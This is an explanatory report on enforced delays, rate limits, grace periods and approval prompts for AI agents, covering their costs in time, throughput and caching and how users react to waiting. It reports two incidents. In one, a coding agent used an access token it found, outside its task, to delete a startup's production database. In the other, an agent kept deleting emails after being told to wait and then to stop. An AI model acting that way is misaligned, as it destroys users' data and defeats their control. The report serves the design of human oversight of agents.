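# What it costs to slow AI agents down, and whether delaying only risky actions is enough

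## Enforced delays and the case for using them selectively

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Each action, or tool call, uses a tool once, for example to read a file, run a command or send an email. Agents act quickly and sometimes wrongly, and one remedy is an enforced delay, a wait that something outside the agent imposes before an action takes effect. During the wait, a person or a monitor (a second program that checks the agent's actions) can cancel the action.

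Developers can delay every action (a blanket delay) or only the actions they class as risky (a selective delay). A blanket delay requires no judgement about which actions are dangerous, but it slows file searches and test runs as well as deletions and payments. Advocates of selective delay expect it to keep most of the protection while adding little waiting time. Whether they are right depends on how agents work and how they do damage.

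### How an agent works, and how fast

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness, which runs a loop. The harness passes the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model, which produces the next call. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call.

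ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes an everyday task for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Asked to fix a bug in a program's login code, the agent might open a handful of files, run the test suite to find the failures, change the code, test it, fix a style error and test again. Bigger jobs take many more steps. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's reply.

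The harness can delay an action without the model's cooperation, because the model only writes the call and the harness executes it. The service that receives the call, such as a mail server, can also delay it. But waits inside the loop add up. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its action at step $t$, $a_t$, based on its current observation, $o_t$, and its earlier actions. Executing $a_t$ changes the state of the environment, which supplies the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. Holding $a_t$ therefore delays every later step that depends on its result.

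Without a delay, a command usually runs too quickly for anyone to intervene. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and it used the token to call the deletion function. Railway's API checked the token and ran the command immediately, as it would have for any script. Railway's web dashboard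 already delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours, but the agent had not used the dashboard. Railway later recovered the data.

Slower accidents can also be hard to interrupt. In February 2026 Summer Yue of Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until Yue approved. Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange. Yue's messages run from a puzzled question at 6:00 PM to an order in capitals to stop at 6:03, and the agent kept running deletion commands throughout. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The inbox was so large that it had triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. That instruction existed only as text in the agent's conversation, and nothing outside the agent enforced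 the delay.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how agents generate a mass of intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The material is dense and spread across components that can change or disappear before a reviewer gets to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, especially where several of them interact. A delay gives reviewers more time, but it helps only if a person or a monitor is checking what the agent does.

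### Fixed waits, rate limits and grace periods

The most direct method is a fixed wait before each action. Before the agent clicks or types anything, CowPilot, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, highlights the target on the web page and briefly explains the step. After at most five seconds, it carries out the step unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and give control back, as often as necessary. Ou and colleagues chose this design so that users could catch errors without approving every step.

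Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also pauses so that the user can step in, but once per plan instead of once per action. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin draws up a plan, waits thirty seconds by default for comments and then proceeds. Cognition's announcement of Devin 2.1 describes another rule, under which the agent waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead. This rule is already selective, but it depends on the agent's confidence and doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

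A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, suggests starting with a cap of 50 sends an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox an agent controls. Its sample code counts the emails sent in the past hour. The cap does not space actions out, so an agent could send all 50 emails in the first minute and then have to stop for most of an hour. At 50 an hour, it would reach the daily cap in four hours. The documentation distinguishes an email to the wrong person from a runaway loop that floods every inbox, and the cap is meant to address the flood.

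A grace period holds an action in a queue, and the action takes effect when the period ends unless someone cancels it. Gmail's undo button works this way. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, as O'Reilly's *Temporary Undo* explains, so Gmail shows the button for a few seconds before sending the message. Railway's 48-hour delay is also a grace period. In its release notes of 1 May, Railway (2026) extended the delay to deletions made through the programming interface, citing the agent that had deleted a production database. In these "soft" deletions, the system marks the data as deleted immediately but erases it only after the 48 hours are over.

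A fixed wait stops the agent's loop, while a grace period lets the agent move on to the next step once it learns that its action is queued. This works well when later steps don't need the result, as with most outgoing email. When they do need it, the agent has to wait anyway, unless the service can provide a provisional result, as a soft delete does.

### How a delay differs from an approval prompt

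An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person responds. LangChain's LangGraph, a library many developers use to build agents, saves the agent's state and waits "indefinitely until you resume execution", according to its documentation. The reviewer can approve the proposed tool call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer directly if the agent has asked a question.

Suppose an agent that handles a shop's correspondence has written a reply to one customer and is about to send it to another. Fixing the mistake takes one click while the reply is still a draft, as Nylas observes of agent-written mail in general, but nobody can recall the reply once it is sent. What happens to this email depends on which of the four controls is in place.

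| Control | When the email leaves | What the agent does meanwhile | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait of 30 seconds | After 30 seconds | Stands still | It goes out |
| Rate limit of 50 an hour | At once, unless 50 have left in the past hour | Carries on up to the cap | It goes out |
| Grace period of 30 seconds | After 30 seconds | Moves on to other work | It goes out |
| Approval prompt | When a person says yes | Stands still | It stays unsent |

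The rate limit does not delay the email if it is the shop's twelfth of the hour. The fixed wait and the grace period both give the owner thirty seconds to notice the wrong address, which is not enough if the owner is at lunch. Only the prompt holds the email until the owner returns, but it also holds every correct email until then.

The designer Clayton Miller calls the grace period "delayed passive confirmation", which fits because the action goes ahead unless the user objects. With a prompt, the action does not go ahead without approval. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system in which a control layer can hold an action for a human decision and treats it as rejected if a time limit expires first. If the person approves, the action goes through all the permission checks again, since permissions may have changed while it waited.

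Neither default is right for every case. A prompt protects an absent owner, but it stops the work, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. A delay lets the work continue unless someone objects in time. Developers can combine the two, as in Devin, where a button labelled "Wait for my approval" turns the thirty-second window into a prompt.

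### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The closest thing to an agreed international position on slowing and stopping agents dates from July 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a conference in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The eighth, interruptibility, requires that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

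Under this principle, developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, which is the safeguard that Yue's inbox lacked. They should also make it possible to redirect an agent without ending the whole job, and grade interventions "from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination". Throttling means slowing the agent down, for instance with a rate limit on its tool calls. Bengio and colleagues cite an IBM framework in which throttling is the mildest step on a "containment ladder". The companies that deploy agents should set the thresholds for each step in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

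Throttling in this scheme is a response to a problem that somebody has already detected. A standing delay applies before anyone suspects a problem, so the principle of interruptibility alone does not settle whether agents should have one. The tenth principle, human oversight, is more relevant. It is based on the view that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions, and it calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The report cites guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator that lists four triggers for such a decision: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

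### The argument for selective delay

Abdelwahab says Railway designs its products to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The argument for applying this principle to agents in general has four premises.

1. Delays are expensive when they apply to every action.
2. Most serious harm passes through a small class of actions.
3. Developers can recognise that class in advance.
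4. Delaying that class leaves most work as fast as before.

The first premise is the reason to delay only some actions. Waiting thirty seconds before each of 200 consecutive actions adds an hour and forty minutes to a job, and a user who has to sit through it may give up on the agent or switch the delay off. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that oversight in general can be burdensome enough to undermine agents' ability to work autonomously, which is what makes them worth having. If the premise is false, perhaps because most agents work overnight and nobody minds when they finish, there is no reason to be selective. Delaying every action would then be better, because no action could be misclassified.

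The second premise is that serious harm comes from a small class of actions. The candidates are actions that nobody can undo, actions that cost a lot of money, and actions that people or systems outside the user's control can see or act on. If an agent reads 150 files and then emails a summary to a client, only the email belongs to this class. The opposing view is that harm builds up through many ordinary steps, none of which would look worth delaying. Because the premise covers only serious harm, a selective delay could let through any number of small mistakes and still serve its purpose.

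The second premise could hold without the third. Investigators might find after every accident that one action did the damage, even if no rule could have identified that action beforehand. For a selective delay to work, the system has to classify each call before it runs, using the tool's name, the inputs and whatever is known about the setting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that already attempt this with "escalation triggers", which let an agent run freely but stop it for human input on signals such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by how far someone can restore what the call changed. Any such sorting can miss a dangerous call or delay a harmless one, and delaying harmless calls reduces the savings expected under the fourth premise.

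*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) almost states the fourth premise outright. It proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" ahead of time. Actions inside the envelope, all of them reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate, run at machine speed, and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside it queue for approval, and the machine cannot take any that are too urgent to wait. The proposal comes from computer security, where waiting can itself do harm. For example, if an intruder is copying data off a computer, pausing before disconnecting it lets the intruder take more.

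However, delaying only a small class of actions can still slow a job considerably. Holding one action near the start can hold up everything after it, while the same wait on a final email delays only that email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for software that traces which planned actions depend on a held one and carries on with the rest. The time saved depends on how much of the job can proceed without the held action's result.

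## What a delay costs in time and throughput

Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions, one after another, and finishes its job in time $T$ when nothing holds it up. Now the harness makes a share $f$ of those actions wait $d$ seconds each. That makes $nf$ waits, which add $nfd$ seconds, so the job takes $T + nfd$. Dividing by $T$ gives the slowdown, the factor by which the delay stretches the job:

$$\text{slowdown} = 1 + \frac{nfd}{T}$$

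If a job of 100 actions normally takes 10 minutes, delaying every action by 30 seconds adds 50 minutes, so the job takes an hour. Delaying only 20 of the actions adds 10 minutes, and delaying one adds 30 seconds.

| Actions delayed | Time spent waiting | Length of the job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 1.05 |

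Delaying 20 actions instead of 100 cuts the total delay from 50 minutes to 10, but the job still takes twice as long as it would with no delay.

The average time per action is $t = T/n$, so the slowdown is also $1 + fd/t$. This depends on the length of the delay relative to $t$, not on the number of actions, so a job ten times as long suffers the same slowdown if the agent works at the same pace. That pace varies a good deal between agents. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran customer-service agents on a public benchmark, where a typical conversation had nine steps and lasted about 33 seconds. A 30-second wait at every step would add four and a half minutes and make the conversation about nine times as long. Agents that operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and clicking are slower. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 666 seconds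 per task for one such agent, and its timings imply about 29 steps. The same wait at every step would add more than 14 minutes but make the task only 2.3 times as long.

The formula also gives the share of actions that a developer can delay without exceeding a chosen slowdown. For a job to take at most a tenth longer, $fd/t$ must stay at or below 0.1. With six seconds per action and a 30-second delay, the developer can delay at most two actions in every hundred. Whether a rule can be that selective depends on how many of the agent's actions are risky.

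A blanket delay lengthens a job proportionally more when the model is faster. If the 100-action job took five minutes instead of ten, the delay would still add 50 minutes, and the job would take 55 minutes, eleven times its undelayed length. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the delayed job by only five minutes, from 60 to 55.

### Waits that add up and waits that cost nothing

The formula assumes that each delayed action holds up the next one, which is fair for most current agents. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled ten representative agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Seven of them, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are built mainly as a plain loop of model calls and tool calls. Every action in such a loop lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing time, so the delays add up.

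Other applications have branches that run in parallel. Suppose an agent preparing a report has one sub-agent analyse sales figures, which takes six minutes, while another collects press coverage, which takes four. Combining the results takes two more minutes, so the job takes eight minutes and the critical path runs through the sales analysis. The press coverage is ready two minutes before it is needed, so four 30-second delays in that branch don't change the finishing time. A fifth would make the job 30 seconds longer, as would a single delay in the sales branch.

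Waits can also overlap. If the model asks for ten independent tool calls in one reply, holding all ten together adds 30 seconds to the job, while holding and releasing them one by one adds five minutes. The product $nf$ should therefore count only the waits that follow one another on the critical path, which can be far fewer than the delayed actions. Holding an email for a grace period often doesn't delay the job, although the recipient still gets the email 30 seconds late.

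### More agents can make up for a fixed wait

So far the cost has been latency, the time from a request to its result. A company that runs many agents may care more about throughput, the amount of work they finish per hour. A rule from the study of queues connects the two. As Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which items arrive, multiplied by the average time each one spends there:

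$$L = \lambda W$$

For agents, $L$ is the number of jobs in progress, $\lambda$ (lambda) the arrival rate and $W$ the time per job. In one of their examples, five mothers arrive at a maternity ward each day and stay for 2.5 days on average, so the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average.

Little's law follows from using the same area to calculate two averages. If the number of jobs in progress is plotted against time over a long period, the area under the curve divided by the length of the period is the average number of jobs in progress. The area is also the total time that all the jobs spent in the system, because each job in progress adds a minute to that total every minute. Dividing the area by the number of jobs therefore gives the average time per job. The average number of jobs in progress equals this average time multiplied by the number of jobs per unit of time, which is the arrival rate.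 The law requires a steady state, in which jobs do not pile up indefinitely, but it holds for any number of servers and any order of service. Little and Graves also show that it is exact for a day that begins and ends with an empty system, however unevenly jobs arrive. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* defends such finite versions on the ground that all real observation covers a finite time.

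Suppose a company receives one of the ten-minute jobs above every minute. Without a delay, it has ten jobs in progress on average, so it needs ten agents. A blanket delay of 30 seconds raises the time per job to 60 minutes, so the company needs 60 agents. Delaying only 20 actions per job requires 20 agents, and delaying only one requires between ten and eleven. In each case the company still finishes 60 jobs an hour, but customers wait longer for each job. If it keeps only ten agents under the blanket delay, it finishes ten jobs an hour and its backlog grows by 50 jobs every hour.

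A shared rate limit, by contrast, caps the agents' combined throughput. Suppose all the company's agents together may take 600 actions an hour. At 100 actions per job, they can finish at most six jobs an hour, which one undelayed agent can already do alone. Adding agents therefore doesn't raise throughput, and by Little's law the time per job grows with the number of agents.

| Agents at work | With a 30-second wait before every action | With a shared cap of 600 actions an hour |
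|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 job an hour, 60 minutes each | 6 jobs an hour, 10 minutes each |
| 6 | 6 jobs an hour, 60 minutes each | 6 jobs an hour, 60 minutes each |
| 60 | 60 jobs an hour, 60 minutes each | 6 jobs an hour, 10 hours each |

If the cap applies to each agent separately, adding agents restores the throughput, as it does with a fixed wait. But then the cap no longer limits how much the agents can do in total. For example, Nylas suggests a cap of 50 emails an hour per mailbox, which would let a company with ten mailboxes send 500 an hour.

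Running more agents does not give the people who watch them more time, either. At one job a minute with a blanket delay of 30 seconds, 100 actions a minute enter their waiting period, and 50 are waiting at any moment. A person checking them for mistakes during the delay would have 0.6 seconds for each. If only 20 actions per job were delayed, the person would have three seconds for each, and if only one were, a minute.

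### What a waiting agent holds

Each added agent also needs somewhere to run. Some cloud platforms reserve a separate virtual machine for every conversation and keep it reserved while the agent waits. On Amazon's AgentCore, one such platform, Sreenivasa found that agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each reply from the model and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. The platform therefore reserved a thousand virtual machines for every thousand conversations, though two to 15 processor cores could have done the work. An enforced delay keeps each machine reserved for longer without adding any computation.

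A delay costs little money. AgentCore charges for memory during a wait but not for processor time, and Sreenivasa calculates that hosting an agent costs a few per cent of what the model's tokens cost. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that providers count to measure a model's input and output.) Capacity is the tighter constraint. In most regions an AgentCore account can have 2,500 active sessions, including idle ones. By Little's law, the account can handle about 75 new conversations per second if each lasts 33 seconds. If 30-second waits at nine steps lengthen each conversation to 303 seconds, it can handle only about eight. Running agents in parallel makes up for a fixed wait only until they reach such a limit.

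Some platforms avoid this problem. Lambda durable functions, an Amazon service for long-running workflows, stop counting toward the quota while they wait for a timer, and an enforced delay is a timer. Developers can also move an idle agent's files and memory to cheaper storage. That matters most for agents with large working environments, which used up to 28 gigabytes of memory per session in tests by Chang and colleagues. Moving idle state out this way cut memory use by a factor of 4.6.

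A paused agent can tie up scarce memory on the GPU, the processor that runs the model. As the model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so that it need not recompute them for each new token it writes. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, measured how pausing agents mid-job affects a busy server. With 72 paused agents, keeping all their caches on the GPU cut the rate at which the server completed other requests by 41 per cent. When the server could discard the caches of paused agents, the rate hardly fell, but a resuming agent took about 0.7 seconds to produce its first token instead of 0.07. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis of agents in production, describes the same competition for memory between waiting and active conversations.

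For an enforced delay, moving the cache to the server's ordinary memory is clearly better than keeping it on the GPU. The move adds 0.6 seconds, which hardly matters after a 30-second wait, whereas a cache left on the GPU takes capacity from other users throughout. Choi and Joshi calculate that on their hardware the move is worthwhile once a pause exceeds about one second.

### Waits that outlast the prompt cache

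Companies that sell access to models also keep key-value caches between requests. Since the harness resends the conversation at every step, most of each request is text the model has already processed. If the provider still has the cache, it charges much less for that text. If the cache has expired, the model has to process the conversation from the beginning.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the cache lifetime and prices in force in December 2026. By default, the cache lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no charge. The five minutes start when a request begins, so if the model takes four minutes to reply, only about one minute is left for running the tool and any delay. For Claude Fable 5.2, a million tokens of input cost \$8 at the base rate, \$0.20 when they come from the cache, and \$10 when the provider has to process and store them again. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens,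 the next step therefore costs \$0.02 if the cache is still active and \$1 if it has expired.

A 30-second delay rarely changes the cost of rereading the conversation, but a six-minute delay always raises it. If the conversation stays at about 100,000 tokens over 100 steps, rereading it costs \$2 when no action waits. One six-minute delay raises this to \$2.98, 20 such delays raise it to \$21.60, and delaying every action raises it to \$100. (These figures leave out the model's replies and the new text at each step, which cost about the same in every case.) Cost alone therefore favours selective delay. A 50-minute wait costs the same as a six-minute one, because the increase depends on whether the wait crosses a threshold.

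Paying for a longer cache lifetime removes most of this cost. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, which costs \$16 instead of \$10 per million tokens stored on the same model, and reads cost the same. The harness stores each new stretch of conversation only once, so building up 100,000 tokens costs \$1.60 instead of \$1. A single expiry late in the job would cost more than the extra \$0.60.

OpenAI keeps cached text longer by default. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, and developers who reuse text over longer gaps can pay for 12 hours. Some older models lose their cache after five to ten minutes without use. A 48-hour grace period like Railway's would outlast all of these lifetimes, but the agent keeps working during it, and each step renews the cache.

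### When the world changes during the wait

An agent chooses an action based on its last observation. If the situation changes before the action takes effect, the action may no longer fit. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separate four moments in each step: the environment changes, the agent gets an observation, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. They call an action invalidated if it was correct when the decision became final but wrong by the time the application received it. An enforced delay lengthens the time in which this can happen.

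In their simplest test, an agent has to click on a moving balloon. The agent hit the balloon every time when the screen froze while it was thinking. When the balloon kept moving at eight pixels a second, the agent's clicks arrived before the deadline but always missed, because it clicked where the balloon had been.

Delay does less harm in ordinary desktop work, according to Su and colleagues. They tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking at the screen and acting on it. With one model, something on the screen changed during the gap in 17.4 per cent of steps. Most of these changes did not matter, since the target itself had changed in only 1.2 per cent of the actions aimed at a particular spot.

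In both results, the gap came from the model's own thinking time, not an imposed delay. If relevant changes kept arriving at the same rate, a further 30 seconds of delay would raise the 1.2 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. This estimate is probably too high for a desktop, because some of the changes there are after-effects of the agent's own last action, which settled within a median of 1.2 seconds. It could well be too low for a live dashboard or an auction.

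The obvious remedy is to check the action again just before it takes effect. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, in which a small, fast model checks the screen ten times a second while the large model thinks. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still in place, and simple rules turn its answers into decisions. NightWatch can interrupt the large model's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has changed, or wake the agent as soon as the screen settles. In one colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent's next attempt succeeded.

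On 49 web tasks with changing pages, 3.6 per cent of NightWatch's targeted actions went to a target that had changed. Without the check before each action, this rose to 15.9 per cent, and the success rate fell from 44.2 to 36.1 per cent. The rise in misdirected actions is the more reliable result, because with so few tasks the success rate varied by several points between runs.

A crude check can lower an agent's success rate. Su and colleagues also tried an earlier method that compares the pixels before each click and rejects the click if they differ. With this check, the agent succeeded on fewer of the same web tasks than with no check (33.3 per cent against 39.5), mostly because the method could not distinguish a harmless page refresh from a change that mattered. Under an enforced delay, a false alarm would waste more time, because the replacement action might also have to wait the full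 30 seconds.

Chen and Wang compared three responses when the check finds a real change: carrying out the original action, asking the model to decide again, and keeping the decision but correcting its details, such as the position of the click. Asking again added up to 6.1 seconds, which could cause a failure. With a balloon moving at two pixels a second, the original click always hit, but the click made after the model decided again always missed. Correcting the position took about a thousandth of a second and worked every time, even at four pixels a second, where the other two responses always failed. When the screen changed once and then stayed still, asking again worked in at least 98 per cent of trials. When the change reversed what the agent should do, as with a trading signal that flipped from one instruction to the other, correcting the details could not help, and the model had to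 decide again.

Movement on the screen causes fewer problems for actions that name their target. An instruction to delete a file by name still works after 30 seconds, even if the file's icon has moved. But the reason for an action can also disappear during the delay. While a shop's reply is waiting to be sent, the customer may write again to say that the parcel has arrived, and the reply is then correct but no longer needed.

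Last-second corrections can also defeat the purpose of the delay. If a person spends 30 seconds checking a payment and the harness then updates the amount, the person hasn't checked the payment that goes through. Moving a click so that it still lands on the same button doesn't cause this problem. A change to the recipient, the amount or the wording should restart the delay, even though this lengthens the job and leaves more time for conditions to change.

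## How people react to waiting while they watch

A 30-second delay adds the same time to a job whether or not anyone is watching, but a user who is watching has to wait. Researchers studied how people react to slow computers long before AI agents existed.

### Rules of thumb from before AI

Interface designers have long worked with three limits, which the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised in the 1990s and restates in *Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024). If a computer responds within 0.1 seconds, people feel that they caused the result. Up to one second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. Up to ten seconds, they can keep their attention on the task, although they wish the computer were faster. After that their minds wander, and they have to reorient when the response arrives. By these limits, a 30-second delay before every action would break a watching user's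 concentration every time.

The evidence behind these limits is thin. An article in the Web Performance Calendar traces Nielsen's numbers to Miller's *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968) and objects that Nielsen applied them to the web without testing them. Miller, who worked at IBM, expected the acceptable wait to vary with what people were using the computer for.

Google later tested much shorter waits on real users. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google's servers delayed the results page by 50 to 400 milliseconds for some users, over four or six weeks. A delay of 50 milliseconds had no measurable effect. At 100 milliseconds, people made 0.2 per cent fewer searches a day, and at 400 milliseconds 0.59 per cent fewer. The effect grew with time. People who had the 400-millisecond delay from the start searched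 0.44 per cent less than the control group in the first three weeks and 0.74 per cent less in the next three. They still searched 0.21 per cent less in the five weeks after Google removed the delay.

These reductions are tiny, and a web search is easy to skip, whereas someone who has already given an agent a job has more reason to wait. Their growth over time matters more here, because most experiments on waiting for AI last an hour or less per person and could miss irritation that builds up over weeks.

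### Waiting for a chatbot's answer

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to do three short writing tasks with the help of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become an artist. The server began generating each answer at once but withheld it until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released the text at the same speed for everyone. The delay was the same for all of a participant's answers, and participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited.

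The length of the wait did not significantly change how many prompts people sent, which averaged 6.2 for those with creation tasks and 5.1 for those with advice tasks. People also copied and pasted answers and started new chats about equally often regardless of the wait.

This was a mild test of patience. With five or six prompts each, people in the 20-second groups waited about a minute and a half to two minutes longer than those in the 2-second groups, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. A blanket delay, by contrast, can add 50 minutes to a single job. Tan and colleagues also paid people for completing the session, and they note that participants faced no deadline or other real consequences of waiting.

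The wait did affect what people thought of the answers.

| Wait before each answer | Share who noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 26.6 per cent | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66.3 per cent | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 81.5 per cent | 6.11 |

People rated the 2-second answers as less thoughtful than the slower ones, although the same model wrote them all. They also rated the 2-second answers as less useful than the 9-second answers (6.19 against 6.44). The usefulness rating for the 20-second answers did not differ significantly from either.

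Both effects are small. Tan and colleagues report that, with the effect of task type removed, the wait accounts for 3.7 per cent of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings and 3.2 per cent of the variation in usefulness ratings (partial eta squared of 0.037 and 0.032). The wait did not affect participants' ratings of five other qualities, including clarity and trustworthiness.

Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the wait had no effect) by seven. After this correction, thoughtfulness only just passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, at 4.9 per cent, and usefulness fails it, at about 20 per cent, so the evidence for an effect on thoughtfulness is stronger.

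Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. About 45 per cent said it had little or no effect, and 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Complaints were more common when the delay was 20 seconds. One participant wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". Twenty people suspected a technical problem, mostly those who had the longest waits and were doing advice tasks, and ten described frustration, anxiety or distraction. However, average frustration scores were between 10 and 17 out of 100 in every group.

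Twelve people changed how they used the chatbot, seven of them in the 20-second groups. Some put everything they could think of into one prompt to avoid waiting for another answer. Users of a slow agent might similarly give it broader instructions and check in less often, which would leave them fewer chances to correct it.

People are less patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop clerk. A language model generated the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. With longer waits, people found the characters less engaging and less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. When asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 chose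 one that had taken 6.5 seconds to reply. In the text experiment, by contrast, an even longer wait of 9 seconds improved ratings.

Speech itself probably explains part of the difference. In human conversation, the gap between speakers averages less than a second, so a pause of several seconds suggests that something has gone wrong. The design of the two experiments may also matter. Maslych and colleagues had every participant experience all three speeds, whereas Tan and colleagues gave each person only one, with nothing to compare it to. Users of an agent with a selective delay would be able to compare, because most of its actions would go through at once.

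A pause may make an answer seem more thoughtful without making people more likely to believe it. In *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) gave people answers to simple and complex questions after either 0.4 or 6 seconds and asked whether they believed them. Lavnikevich predicted that the longer wait would make people more likely to believe answers to complex questions and less likely to believe answers to simple ones. The results leaned that way in a text chat with 36 people but not in a voice version with 34, and the effect was not statistically significant in either. With so few people, Lavnikevich could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on thoughtfulness. Participants knew that half the answers were wrong but believed 64.7 per cent of them in the text chat and 68.2 per cent in the voice version.

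### Intercom's test on real customers

Customers can leave a slow conversation more easily than participants can leave a laboratory study. Intercom sells a customer-support agent called Fin to other companies, and in late 2024 it slowed Fin down in a tenth of its conversations. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that Intercom added 5 seconds in 4 per cent of conversations, 10 seconds in 3 per cent, 15 seconds in 2 per cent and 20 seconds in 1 per cent. Intercom chose these proportions to match the natural variation in Fin's speed, so that nobody would notice the experiment. It received no complaints about speed that it could trace to the added delays.

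Fin was already slow, so the experiment compared long waits with longer ones. Tabacof writes that by March 2025 Intercom had cut the median time before an answer began to appear to seven seconds, 60 per cent below its peak, which puts the peak at about 17 seconds.

Intercom's main measure of success, the resolution rate, rose by up to two percentage points with the added delay. But the rate includes both confirmed and assumed resolutions. A resolution is confirmed when the customer clicks a button to say that the answer helped. It is assumed when Fin delivers an answer with sources and the customer neither gives feedback nor asks for a human. A conversation would therefore count as an assumed resolution even if the customer got tired of waiting and closed the window before seeing the answer.

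Most of the rise came from assumed resolutions. Tabacof had expected this, because slower answers make more people leave. The measure therefore counts some of the harm from the delay as a success. It also affects revenue, since Intercom charges its clients for each resolution. A developer who used the same measure to test a safety delay could conclude that customers liked the delay when more of them were giving up.

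The increase in confirmed resolutions is harder to dismiss. Positive feedback rose by up to 0.4 percentage points, or four conversations in every thousand. It would have fallen if impatient customers had simply left before reaching the button. Negative feedback did not rise, and satisfaction scores showed no clear change, though they come only from customers who answer a survey afterwards and may miss those who left. Intercom found similar results in two further experiments, one on an older and much faster bot that did not use a language model.

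Intercom made Fin faster anyway. Tabacof argues that its clients, who pay for the service, would rather give their own customers the best possible experience than raise the resolution rate slightly. When a new version of Fin is faster, Intercom now also tests a third version that has the same improvements but responds at the old speed. Otherwise a better version could look worse merely because it made people wait less.

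### Silence or step-by-step updates

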